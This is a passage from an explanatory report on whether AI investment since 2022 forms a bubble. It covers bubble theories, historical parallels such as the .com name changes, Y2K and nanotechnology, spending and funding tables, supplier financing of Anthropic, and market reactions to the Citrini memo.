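The framework is partly circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if novices were entering the market and investors shared an identifiable story, so two of their four factors are present in every bubble by definition. A more informative test would be how well the factors predict rises and falls in price, which can be measured without judging whether investors were foolish. Goldfarb and Kirsch did try the finished framework on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery. They also acknowledge cases in which their theory predicted a bubble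 and none came.

### How AI scores

In a 2025 interview, Goldfarb gave AI the full 8 points and said there was "no question" that it had the hallmarks of a bubble. At the time, the leading labs were still private, so most people could invest in AI only through companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The case for a high score has since become stronger in some respects and weaker in others.

The biggest change is in pure plays, companies whose shares are a direct bet on one technology. SpaceX recast itself as an AI company before selling shares to the public in the summer of 2026. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that SpaceX told investors its AI sales might eventually reach $26.5 trillion, more than China's yearly output. But SpaceX also launches rockets, so its shares are only partly a bet on AI. Anthropic is much closer to a pure play, and *Anthropic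 IPO opens retail access to AI at scale* (Randall, 2026) described its listing in November as the first chance for individual investors to buy into frontier AI.

Novices can now take part easily. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its offering, or as much as $16 billion of shares, for individual investors. Not all of these buyers are inexperienced. Many more people will own Anthropic through index funds in their retirement accounts, according to Revell's *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026). These savers add to demand without having heard any story, so their money is poor evidence that people believe one.

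It is still very uncertain who will profit from AI. Chipmakers have earned enormous sums, but EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) warned that AI software might become a commodity with thin margins. By November 2026, as Landymore describes, some business customers had capped their spending on AI tools or begun to mix in cheaper Chinese models. But uncertainty about demand has fallen. The journalist Derek Thompson lost confidence in the theory that AI is a bubble in 2026 because AI companies' revenue was growing at a historic rate along with their spending, while in earlier booms revenue had lagged behind.

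Stories about AI also fit the pattern. Millions of people have used a chatbot, much as investors in eToys could buy toys from it, and people like to invest in things they know. In Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025), Lee Vinsel, who coined the term "criti-hype", said that bubbles tend to form around technologies that the public sees as transformative from the start. All three scholars Tech Brew consulted thought AI was in a bubble.

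Goldfarb and Kirsch's theory concerns stories about commercial success and gives little reason to think that fear attracts investors. One of their examples suggests the opposite, since interest in airships came to a halt after the *Hindenburg* caught fire in 1937. But people who saw that disaster learned that airships were unreliable, whereas the extinction story portrays AI as extremely capable. The *Hindenburg* is therefore a better guide to what might follow an embarrassing AI failure than to the effect of a warning about superintelligence.

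A score of 8 also doesn't show whether AI shares are overpriced. If AI soon does most office work, today's prices could turn out to be low, even though novices are investing and the stories are exciting. The framework identifies the conditions in which investors are likely to overpay, but judging whether they have requires a separate estimate of future earnings.

### When optimists set the price

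A story can raise a share price without persuading the average investor. The economist Edward Miller explained how in 1977, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) includes his explanation among the main theories of why bubbles last.

Suppose a company sells 20 shares and 100 investors can each afford one. Thirty optimists think a share is worth $60, forty moderates think $50 and thirty pessimists think $40. The average estimate is $50, but there are more optimists than shares, so the optimists bid the price up to $60. The other 70 investors don't buy, and their opinions have no effect on the price.

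Now suppose that stories about AI make people disagree more. Optimists hear about cures and abundance and raise their estimate to $90, while pessimists hear about catastrophe and lower theirs to $10. Moderates stay at $50, so the average estimate doesn't change, but the price rises to $90. The stories of catastrophe don't hold the price down because they changed the minds only of people who weren't going to buy, and a warning has to reach the optimists to lower the price.

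Pessimists can influence the price if they can sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later. If 15 of the pessimists in the example did this, there would be 35 shares for sale and only 30 optimists. Moderates would have to buy the last five shares, and the price would fall to $50.

Selling short is risky, however, because someone who correctly judges that a price is too high can still run out of money before it falls. Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the Wharton School, gives an example in Penn Today. An investor who shorts a share at $100 and buys it back at $60 makes $40. If the price climbs to $150 instead, the investor is down $50 and often owes interest on the borrowed share too.

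Pessimists usually cannot borrow a private company's shares to sell short. Investors who doubted OpenAI's or Anthropic's valuation in 2025 could decline to join a funding round, but they could not easily bet against either company. Prices in such rounds therefore reflect the views of the most enthusiastic investors and little of what anyone else thought.

A stock market listing lets investors bet against a lab if enough shares are available to borrow. So far, most of Anthropic's shares are not on the market. The jump in the share price on the first day of trading is not in itself a sign of a bubble, because banks tend to price new shares cautiously and such jumps are common.

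If Miller is right, share prices should tend to fall when early investors and employees become free to sell, even without news about the business. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson found support for this in the dot-com years, when many restrictions on selling expired shortly before the crash, though later research has challenged the connection.

Some buyers may not believe the story either. Goldstein describes how investors in a rising market stop asking what something is worth and ask instead how much higher its price can go. Someone who thinks a share is worth $50 may happily pay $90 for it if another buyer seems likely to pay $100 next month. Such a buyer only needs other people to keep believing the story, or at least to keep acting as though they do.

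### Boom and bust without fools

Prices can also rise and collapse when every investor is reasonable. The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in 2006 that investors might have had good reason to pay the high prices of the late 1990s, because uncertainty about a company's growth can make its shares more valuable.

A standard formula shows why. If a company will pay its shareholders $1 per share next year, the payment then grows at a rate g forever, and investors require a yearly return of r, a share is worth 1/(r − g) dollars. With r at 10 percent and g at 5 percent, the share is worth $20. If growth is instead equally likely to be 2 percent or 8 percent, average growth is still 5 percent, but the share is worth $12.50 in the slow case and $50 in the fast one. The average value rises to $31.25 because fast growth adds $30 to the share's value, while slow growth takes away only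 $7.50.

If investors later learn that growth will be 2 percent, the price falls 60 percent, from $31.25 to $12.50. The drop would look like a burst bubble, although $31.25 was a fair price given what anyone knew at the time.

In 2009, Pástor and Veronesi proposed another reason for a crash, which Wang and Chen think fits AI better than a simple story of mania. While a new technology is small, its failure would hurt few people, and investors can protect themselves by also owning other assets. Once it succeeds and the whole economy adopts it, other assets no longer offer that protection, so investors demand a higher return for holding the shares and the price falls. If the required return in the example rises from 10 to 12 percent, a share with steady growth of 5 percent falls from $20 to about $14.30.

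In the rational account, a story about AI is a forecast that investors weigh against evidence. In Miller's account, the story divides investors into optimists and pessimists, and the optimists set the price. The two accounts can be hard to tell apart after a crash, since both involve high hopes and heavy losses. Goldfarb and Kirsch object that the rational account does not explain why novices so often take part in bubbles. A simpler test is to find a case in which a company's story changed but its business did not.

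### Adding ".com" to a name

In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that took internet-related names between June 1998 and July 1999, mostly by adding ".com" or ".net". They calculated each company's abnormal return, which is the change in its share price beyond what would be expected given the rest of the market.

Over the ten days around the announcement, abnormal returns averaged about 74 percent, enough to raise a $10 share to about $17.40 in a flat market. The gain was similar for companies that did most of their business online and those with almost no connection to the internet. Prices did not fall back in the following months.

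Companies choose when to change their names, and some probably announced a new strategy at the same time. But if investors had been responding to a real change of business, companies that had changed only their names should have gained much less. Many of the 95 companies were also small, and modest buying can move a small company's share price a lot, so the result would not carry over in full to a company the size of Anthropic.

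Rau, Cooper and other colleagues repeated the exercise after the crash, in *Managerial Actions in Response to a Market Downturn* (2005). Investors had earlier paid extra for companies with internet-related names, but now companies that dropped such names saw abnormal returns of about 64 percent over 60 days.

These studies are the clearest evidence that a story alone can move share prices. They examined a story of promise, and none of the companies gained by associating itself with danger.

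### Two scares that came with spending

Fear accompanied heavy spending in the late 1990s, when companies and governments repaired the year-2000 bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banking, electricity and air travel. In *The Economics of Y2K*, the US Department of Commerce (1999) estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem.

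In this case, fear clearly caused the spending, because hardly anybody would otherwise have paid programmers to search through decades-old code. The consultants who sold repairs stood to profit from the warnings, but the fault was real.

Few serious computer failures occurred when the year 2000 arrived. In *The Y2K Scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) argued that much of the money spent on preparing was wasted, because countries and organisations that had done little also had few problems. Others reply that these countries and organisations relied less on old programs and benefited from repairs that software suppliers had made for everyone.

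The money spent on the year-2000 bug, however, went towards removing the danger. The equivalent for AI would be a surge of spending on safety research, security and testing. Critics of AI warnings say that fear draws money into building the systems people fear, but the year-2000 bug offers little support for that. The closest parallel is that some companies replaced their old computers earlier than planned, which benefited the firms that sold new ones.

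Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, is a closer match to AI because it inspired both hope and fear. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler wrote that tiny machines might one day repair human cells, but that machines able to copy themselves might consume all life on Earth, a possibility that became known as "grey goo".

In January 2000 President Bill Clinton proposed a national programme of nanotechnology research. He spoke of detecting tumours only a few cells in size and of storing the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. US government spending on the field grew from about $464 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010.

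The best-known warning came too late to have inspired the programme. *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, brought grey goo to a wide audience in April 2000, three months after Clinton's speech. Drexler's much older book had helped to interest politicians in the subject, including Al Gore, who invited Drexler to testify before a Senate subcommittee in 1992. But the book also promised so much that their interest can hardly be attributed to fear.

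The scientists who wanted money for nanotechnology treated the grey goo scare as a threat to their funding. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had campaigned for the programme, insisted that Drexler's self-copying machines were impossible and accused him of frightening children. If the scare had been helping to raise funds, Smalley would have had little reason to fight it. It had some effect on the budget, as a 2003 law required the programme to study nanotechnology's ethical and environmental effects, but most of the money still went to developing the technology.

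Nanotechnology shows that investors can put large sums into a frightening technology because of its promise, even while its supporters try hard to quiet the fear. It doesn't show whether issuing warnings benefits AI companies, because Smalley tried to calm fears about nanotechnology, whereas some AI company leaders issue the warnings themselves.

### Is AI a bubble?

Wang and Chen tried to answer this question in May 2026 by combining several methods, since each can mislead alone. They would first work out how much each company depends on AI, so that a firm that only mentions AI in its advertising does not count.

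The next step is to estimate what the company is worth from its likely future earnings and compare this with its price. Wang and Chen call the gap "residual exuberance" and define it as the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of the estimated value. A large and growing gap is a bad sign, but the estimate may be too low because the analyst has overlooked a future source of income.

Other tests look for explosive growth, in which a price rises faster the higher it gets. Their weakness is that a young company's sales can also grow explosively. Wang and Chen would add measures of hype, including news coverage and the number of companies selling shares.

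Their last test is whether AI equipment earns back its cost. Each year, revenue from AI must at least cover the equipment's price divided by its useful life, plus running costs and the return that investors require. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, lasts five years and costs $1 billion a year to run, and investors require a 10 percent return. It must bring in $4 billion a year: $2 billion to recover the purchase price, $1 billion for running costs and $1 billion for investors. If the chips become outdated after three years, the figure rises to about $5.3 billion. So the promise story's prediction that AI will advance very quickly can also be a reason to worry about the money already spent.

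Wang and Chen leave the price tests to future research and base their verdict on a review of published evidence. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". Sales strongly support the big chipmakers' valuations, with Nvidia alone taking in $81.6 billion in one quarter. Wang and Chen see more signs of a bubble in highly valued private labs, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centre projects. Prices therefore look most doubtful where earnings are furthest away and investors have little to rely on except a story.

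Economists were still divided at the end of the year. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, declared in April that the AI bubble had peaked, partly because leading AI companies were running short of cash. Seven months later Anthropic sold a record amount of shares, so at least one of those companies could still raise money. Paul Krugman, who had identified the American housing bubble in 2005, also believed by late November that AI was a bubble. But in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman (2026) said he was less sure this time, because AI is a radically new technology and past patterns might not apply. In a conversation published as Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), Jared Bernstein, a former chair of President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, called AI "probably a bubble" but still expected it to raise productivity significantly.

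### What a bubble leaves behind

Bernstein's two opinions are compatible because investors can lose money on things that other people later find useful. *Economic Bubbles Can Be Constructive* (Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes bubbles that help long-term growth from those that only do damage. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* presents the economist Carlota Perez's theory of a repeated pattern, including with railways, electricity and cars, in which speculators pay for more infrastructure than makes financial sense, the bubble bursts, and the rest of the economy then learns to use the infrastructure. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko told Tech Brew that after Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, investors were ruined but traffic kept growing.

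The damage from a crash depends partly on who borrowed. The dot-com crash mostly hurt people who owned shares, and the banking system remained intact. American railway companies had borrowed heavily, and when they could no longer sell their bonds, their failures brought down a major New York bank and led to the panic of 1873. EconoFact points out that later inventions can also make the infrastructure built during a bubble useless. Railways, for example, made many canals useless.

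Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) describes how a spell of excessive optimism could leave the economy permanently richer. High share prices encourage companies to build, and the new equipment raises the income of people who own capital. Because wealthier owners save a larger part of their income, they can keep financing a larger stock of equipment even after the optimism fades. But if it fades before the stock of equipment passes a certain threshold, the economy returns to where it began.

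This model is theoretical and does not show how close the American economy is to such a threshold. AI equipment may also be less durable than the infrastructure of earlier booms, since an AI chip may be out of date in a few years, while a railway line can be used for generations. If a crash left companies unable to replace their chips, the buildings and power connections would probably be the longest-lasting part of what investors had paid for.

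## Where the money for AI has gone and why

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft buy many of those chips and buildings. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on lasting assets in 2026, more than four times what they spent in 2023. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly (2025) gave the common explanation that narrative is "driving all this insane investment". The rival explanation is that customers pay for AI, the models keep improving, and companies build what they expect to sell. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a company can't plan a data centre without some story about its future customers.

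### The record since 2022

The table below combines three kinds of figures. For private investment, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts venture capital and private equity deals worldwide in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. The count includes every kind of AI company, from frontier labs to robotics start-ups.

Most of the capital expenditure figures come from Charles Fitzgerald, who has tracked the biggest technology companies' spending for ten years on the website Platformonomics. The 2026 figure, in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), is the companies' own forecast from October, when they had already spent more than $515 billion. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives the totals for 2024 and 2025, and Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), from the summer, gives the 2023 total. The table's 2022 total comes from Voronoi and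 also includes Oracle's spending.

The last column lists funding rounds, in which a private company sells new shares to a few investors. The valuation covers all of the company's shares, so a lab can raise $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025) describes the rounds of two young labs. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines. The figures for the 2026 rounds come from two small websites, Your AI Reference (2026) and Tech Jack Solutions, and are less certain than the rest.

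| Year | Private investment in AI | Capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Main lab rounds and valuations, 2025 and 2026 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $113.0 billion | $162 billion, including Oracle | |
| 2023 | $104.3 billion | $155 billion | |
| 2024 | $151.5 billion | $251 billion | |
| 2025 | $344.7 billion | $416 billion | OpenAI: $40 billion at $300 billion (March). Safe Superintelligence: $2 billion at $32 billion (April). Thinking Machines: $2 billion at $12 billion (July). Anthropic: $13 billion at $183 billion (September). xAI: $5.3 billion or $10 billion (third quarter) |
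| 2026 | No comparable figure yet | $720–740 billion (forecast) | Anthropic: $30 billion (first quarter). xAI: $20 billion (first quarter). OpenAI: $122 billion at $852 billion (March). Anthropic: $65 billion at $965 billion (May) |

Adding the columns together would count some money twice. If Amazon invests $1 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic spends it on computing from Amazon, and Amazon uses it to buy servers, the same $1 billion is counted as both private investment and capital expenditure. Stanford HAI also publishes a larger total for 2025, $581.7 billion, but that includes mergers and acquisitions, in which much of the money goes to a company's previous owners instead of being used to build anything.

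Not all capital expenditure goes to AI, either. Fitzgerald's totals cover whole companies, and almost $40 billion of Amazon's spending in 2025 went to its retail business. The research group Epoch AI says that companies don't disclose exactly how much they spend on AI infrastructure, and that they define capital expenditure differently. Voronoi counted $448 billion for five companies in 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* gives a total of nearly $500 billion for the same five, including servers that they lease and pay off over several years.

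Reported figures for venture funding differ, even for a single round. For the third quarter of 2025, The Star's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025) reported $5.3 billion for Elon Musk's lab xAI, while the accounting firm KPMG reported $10 billion. For all venture capital that quarter, The Star reported $97 billion and KPMG $120.7 billion.

*Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports a record nine-month total across all industries but fewer deals, so a few very large rounds account for much of the money. In the first quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised $172 billion, over 70 percent of the venture capital that went to AI. AI received about 80 percent of all venture capital in that quarter. *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026) puts AI's share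 in the third quarter at almost two thirds.

Pledges are the easiest figures to misread. Stargate, a data centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, became known for $500 billion, the top of a range that began at $100 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google, spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had promised another $924 billion in purchases. Much of the $924 billion will eventually appear as spending in somebody's accounts, so it shouldn't be added to the $51.4 billion.

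### How a promise becomes a budget

In the 1990s the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how promises about a technology turn into obligations. First, someone claims the technology will achieve something valuable, often to win money or attention for it. If enough companies, governments and suppliers take the claim seriously, they divide up the work and set targets, and the promise becomes a shared agenda. After that, anyone who misses a target seems to be falling behind, even if nobody has checked whether the original promise was sound.

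Moore's law is a standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers came to plan their products around the trend because each assumed its rivals would keep up with it.

For AI, the promise is that more computing power will produce more capable models and therefore more revenue. The agenda consists of chip orders, building plans and yearly spending forecasts, which analysts compare every quarter. In January 2026, the four biggest spenders forecast a little over $640 billion for the year. By July they had raised that to at least $720 billion, and by October they had told investors to expect even more in 2027.

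In late 2024 Microsoft slowed construction, gave up leases on data centres and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly, then reversed that forecast a quarter later. Fitzgerald doesn't know why. Van Lente's theory suggests that Microsoft was afraid of falling behind, but it may have found more customers.

Executives have spoken openly about their fear of investing too little or too slowly. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said on the company's July 2024 earnings call that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to build superintelligence would be worse. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, admitted in October 2026 that spreading the spending over 25 years might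 be more convenient, but called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

The fear of building too little may be reasonable for companies this rich. Google can use extra data centres for Search and YouTube, rent them out or buy fewer servers the next year, but it may lose customers for good if it builds too few.

A lab has less room for error. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) recounts a December 2025 talk in which Amodei said that too little computing capacity could send Anthropic's customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company without enough revenue to pay for it. He said that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten.

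People can also follow the agenda without believing the promise. Storm reports that the head of Goldman Sachs voiced concern about the AI boom to analysts in 2025. Days later, the bank set up a new team to finance AI infrastructure.

### Suppliers who finance their customers

Labs need computers before they have the revenue to pay for them, and the companies that sell computing can increase their sales by helping to finance the purchase. In a supplier-financed deal, the seller invests in the buyer or lends it money, and the buyer spends that money on the seller's products.

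Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic. Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that they have also invested in it, use its models and compete with it. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through notes that convert into shares. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon also offers Anthropic a line of credit that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Forlini lists further potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

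Outside lenders also help finance AI. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported debt deal of about $36 billion, in which a company created for the purpose would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would partly protect some of the lenders if the chips lost too much value.

Supplier financing isn't inherently dishonest, and car makers also lend money to their customers, but it can make demand look stronger than it is. If Google invests in Anthropic and Anthropic spends the money on Google's cloud, Google's sales rise although no outside customer has paid anything. An investor who treats those sales as proof of demand is partly counting Google's own money. If Anthropic then failed, Google would lose both its investment and a large customer.

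Reports of how much Anthropic has committed to spend on computing vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the company's October filing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Forlini calculated $542 billion to $567 billion from the same filing. The amended version of 10 November gives $900.9 billion for all purchase and lease obligations, with payments until 2045.

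Some of Anthropic's spending commitments are more binding than others. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), the company must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for cloud capacity as they deliver it, whether or not it uses that capacity. Its first contract with SpaceX, worth up to $45 billion, let either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital.

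The payments due soon are easier to judge than a total that stretches to 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for the twelve months after September 2026. Its revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year, including $16.28 billion in the first half. It therefore took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at the same pace. Without further growth, a year's revenue would not quite cover a year's commitments, even before salaries. Anthropic's commitments are binding and rely on its own forecast of growth, while most of its customers pay only for what they use and many can leave with little or no notice.

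### Does the money follow revenue?

If investors respond mainly to revenue, a lab's valuation should rise roughly in step with its sales. Anthropic's did for much of 2026. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or $46 billion annualized, and the May funding round valued the company at about 21 times the annualized figure. Its November share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), or about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue. Sales growth can explain nearly all of the increase in valuation between May and November.

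In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's investors were paying for growth that had not happened yet. Kahn reports that the company's first-half revenue rose 1,300 percent in a year, which implies about $1.2 billion for the first half of 2025. Its $183 billion valuation that September was therefore almost 80 times its annualized revenue for those six months, though sales had probably grown over the summer. The growth did follow, but either belief in an exciting story or a careful forecast would have led an investor to buy the shares.

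Some investors funded labs that had no revenue, so they must have had other reasons to invest. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines each raised $2 billion in 2025 before releasing a product. One investor recalled Mira Murati, who founded Thinking Machines, saying that the company had the best AI people, "but we can't answer any questions". Investors did know that Murati and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, had held senior technical posts at OpenAI when it released ChatGPT. The two rounds made up little more than 1 percent of that year's private investment in AI, so investments based on promise alone were a small part of the boom.

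The large technology companies' spending has grown faster than the cash coming in. Epoch AI calculates that the capital expenditure of five companies has grown by about 70 percent a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown by 23 percent a year. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from $209.1 billion to $62.4 billion in a year at the four companies Fitzgerald discusses, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The companies still report profits, because accounting rules let them spread the cost of equipment over its useful life.

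The companies may be building to meet existing demand. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) found in October that demand for AI was strong at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. But spending cannot grow three times as fast as cash for long unless the companies borrow or the new equipment earns a great deal, so executives are relying on a forecast here too.

Some of those forecasts sound ordinary. Fitzgerald counts how often the companies mention superintelligence when they report their earnings, and in October 2026 neither Amazon nor Google mentioned it. Jassy instead predicted that Amazon's cloud business would grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and that it could reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. This is still a story of promise, but investors can check it against sales every quarter. Grander hopes may influence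 executives in private, but Amazon and Google did not use them to justify their spending to shareholders.

The timing of investment gives little support to the idea that stories about AI bring in money quickly. Private investment in AI fell by about 8 percent in 2023, despite the recent release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the statement on extinction. Venture capital was shrinking in most industries at the time. Fitzgerald notes that even Google, alarmed by ChatGPT, took more than a year to speed up its building. If excitement or fear brought in money, most of it arrived later, when the products were also better.

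Spending on AI rose in 2025, although DeepSeek's release of a cheap model that January might have led people to expect a fall. OpenAI raised $40 billion two months after the release, and the four largest spenders increased their capital expenditure by 66 percent over the year. Cheaper models may have convinced them that more people would use AI, or that rivals were catching up.

Individual funding rounds are also hard to match to events. Investors often negotiate for weeks or months before a company announces a round, so they may have agreed to the deal before the model release or public warning that seems to have prompted it. Model releases and lab leaders' comments about AI's dangers are also so frequent that almost any round will fall close to both.

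### Is the spending justified?

Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued in December 2025 that AI investment would fail for four reasons, two of which now look weak. Storm expected customers to pay too little and the cost of running models to rise faster than revenue. At Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the cost of serving customers rose 135 percent while revenue rose 1,300 percent. Storm also thought the strategy of building ever larger models had already begun to fail, but models have improved greatly since then.

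The other two reasons have held up better. Storm warned that AI companies would have to borrow heavily, which is more likely now that their free cash flow has fallen so much. Storm also predicted that shortages of labour, equipment and electricity connections would delay construction. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering computing capacity.

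In *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Levy Economics Institute, Wray (2026) is more concerned with who financed the boom. Wray compares the financing with the arrangements that led to the 2008 financial crisis and expects the bubble to leave waste behind, unlike the dot-com bubble, which left useful networks. The warning about finance could prove right even if AI eventually earns a great deal, because a lender can go bankrupt before the earnings arrive.

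Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, thinks AI is "underhyped". *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025) describes an interview in which he argued that a company that achieved superintelligence would probably be worth far more than any other in history. A made-up example shows how this reasoning can justify a huge budget. If $100 billion of data centres had a 2 percent chance of earning a company $10 trillion, the expected return would be $200 billion, and the investment would be worth making even though it would fail 49 times out of 50.

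However, any budget passes this test if the prize is large enough, and nobody can measure the prize or the chance of winning it. The winner would also have to keep the profit, but if several labs reached superintelligence at about the same time, competition could pass most of the gains on to their customers.

Even the costs are disputed, because they depend on how long the chips last. Google spreads the cost of its servers over six years. The analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren, whom Thornhill cites, estimate that AI chips are useful for the most advanced work for only about three years, although older chips can often do simpler work.

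Funding totals don't show whether stories caused the spending. Better models attract customers and make the promises more believable, so investment would rise whether investors were responding to sales or to stories. The totals also don't show each investor's motives. Two people could each invest a billion dollars in the same lab, one hoping for medical cures and the other impressed by its sales. A small number of executives and fund managers also control much of the money, so public excitement about AI could double without changing their plans.

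Nobody can observe how much companies would have spent if people had told different stories about AI. The closest substitute is a case where the story about a company changed but its business didn't, as when companies added ".com" to their names.

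## How share and bond prices respond to AI stories

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the research firm Citrini posted *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, has fallen 38 percent. The next day the real S&P 500 fell 1 percent, and shares in some of the companies in the memo fell more than 6 percent, although the memo had not changed their businesses.

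### The Citrini memo

The disaster in the memo begins with decisions that make sense for each company. Employers replace office workers with AI to raise profits and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them dismiss more workers. The professionals who lose their salaries then default on part of America's $13 trillion of mortgages (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Output keeps growing, but the income goes to the owners of computing power rather than to ordinary consumers. Citrini called this output "ghost GDP".

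In the memo, AI also undercuts middlemen such as the food delivery company DoorDash. Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* quotes a passage in which programmers with AI tools launch dozens of rival apps within weeks and pass 90 to 95 percent of the delivery fee on to the drivers.

Citrini presented this as a scenario, not a forecast, and the memo contained no new facts. But the firm had a large following because it had been early to recommend investments in AI and weight-loss drugs. The Star's *Time to deflate the artificial intelligence doom bubble* reported nearly 10 million views for Citrini's post on X. Many readers were already nervous. On 9 February Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, had published an essay warning office workers about their jobs, and his post about it drew 85 million views.

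The table shows some of Monday's falls, as reported by The Edge Singapore, Thompson (2026) in *Nobody Knows Anything*, and Choe (2026) in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*.

| Company | Fall on 23 February | Other news that might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% | Anthropic said its coding tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers |
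| CrowdStrike (computer security) | 9.8% | Anthropic had introduced a tool that finds security flaws in code |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | |
| American Express | More than 6.5% | |
| KKR and Blackstone (private investment) | At least 6% | Investors were already selling firms that had lent money to software companies |
| Visa, Mastercard, Uber, Capital One and Apollo | At least 4% | |

IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000, but The Edge Singapore connected the fall with Anthropic's announcement about COBOL. Choe, reporting for the Associated Press, linked the wider market's decline to tariffs and did not mention the memo. On Saturday President Trump had said he would set a new tariff on imports at 15 percent, up from the 10 percent he had announced the day before.

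The fall in DoorDash's shares is the best evidence that the memo itself affected share prices. They fell more than six times as much as the market, and tariffs on imports are unlikely to explain that for a company that delivers restaurant meals. Citrini had also called DoorDash a "poster child" for the businesses that AI would disrupt.

Even so, Citrini may have picked companies whose shares investors were about to sell anyway. Investors had already been selling shares in companies that AI seemed likely to hurt for weeks. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent, more than it did after the memo, and Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that investors were selling such shares then too. A better test would compare the companies in the memo with similar companies that Citrini left out.

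Investors responded as though the whole scenario was still unlikely. If they had previously considered the memo's 38 percent fall in the S&P 500 impossible, and were reacting only to that prospect, a 1 percent drop would mean they now gave it a chance of about 2.6 percent (0.026 × 38 ≈ 1). The true change in belief was probably smaller, since tariffs also affected prices that day.

S&P Global (2026) reported that the index fell only 0.9 percent in February and that seven of its eleven sectors rose, including utilities, which gained 9.9 percent. Much of the selling therefore shifted money from some industries to others, which is what investors would do if they expected AI to take business from software firms but not to wreck the economy.

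Investors did not have to believe the memo to sell, just as buyers in a rising market need not believe the story behind it. A Bank of America economist compares the selling to a bank run that starts with an unfounded rumour (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The week the AI scare turned real*). When many funds own the same software shares, a manager who thinks the memo is nonsense may still sell because others might believe it.

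### Replies and a happier memo

Two days after the memo, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal titled *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. In it, Flight (2026) pointed out that unemployment was 4.28 percent and that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year. These figures were good evidence that the crisis hadn't begun, but they couldn't disprove a story about 2028.

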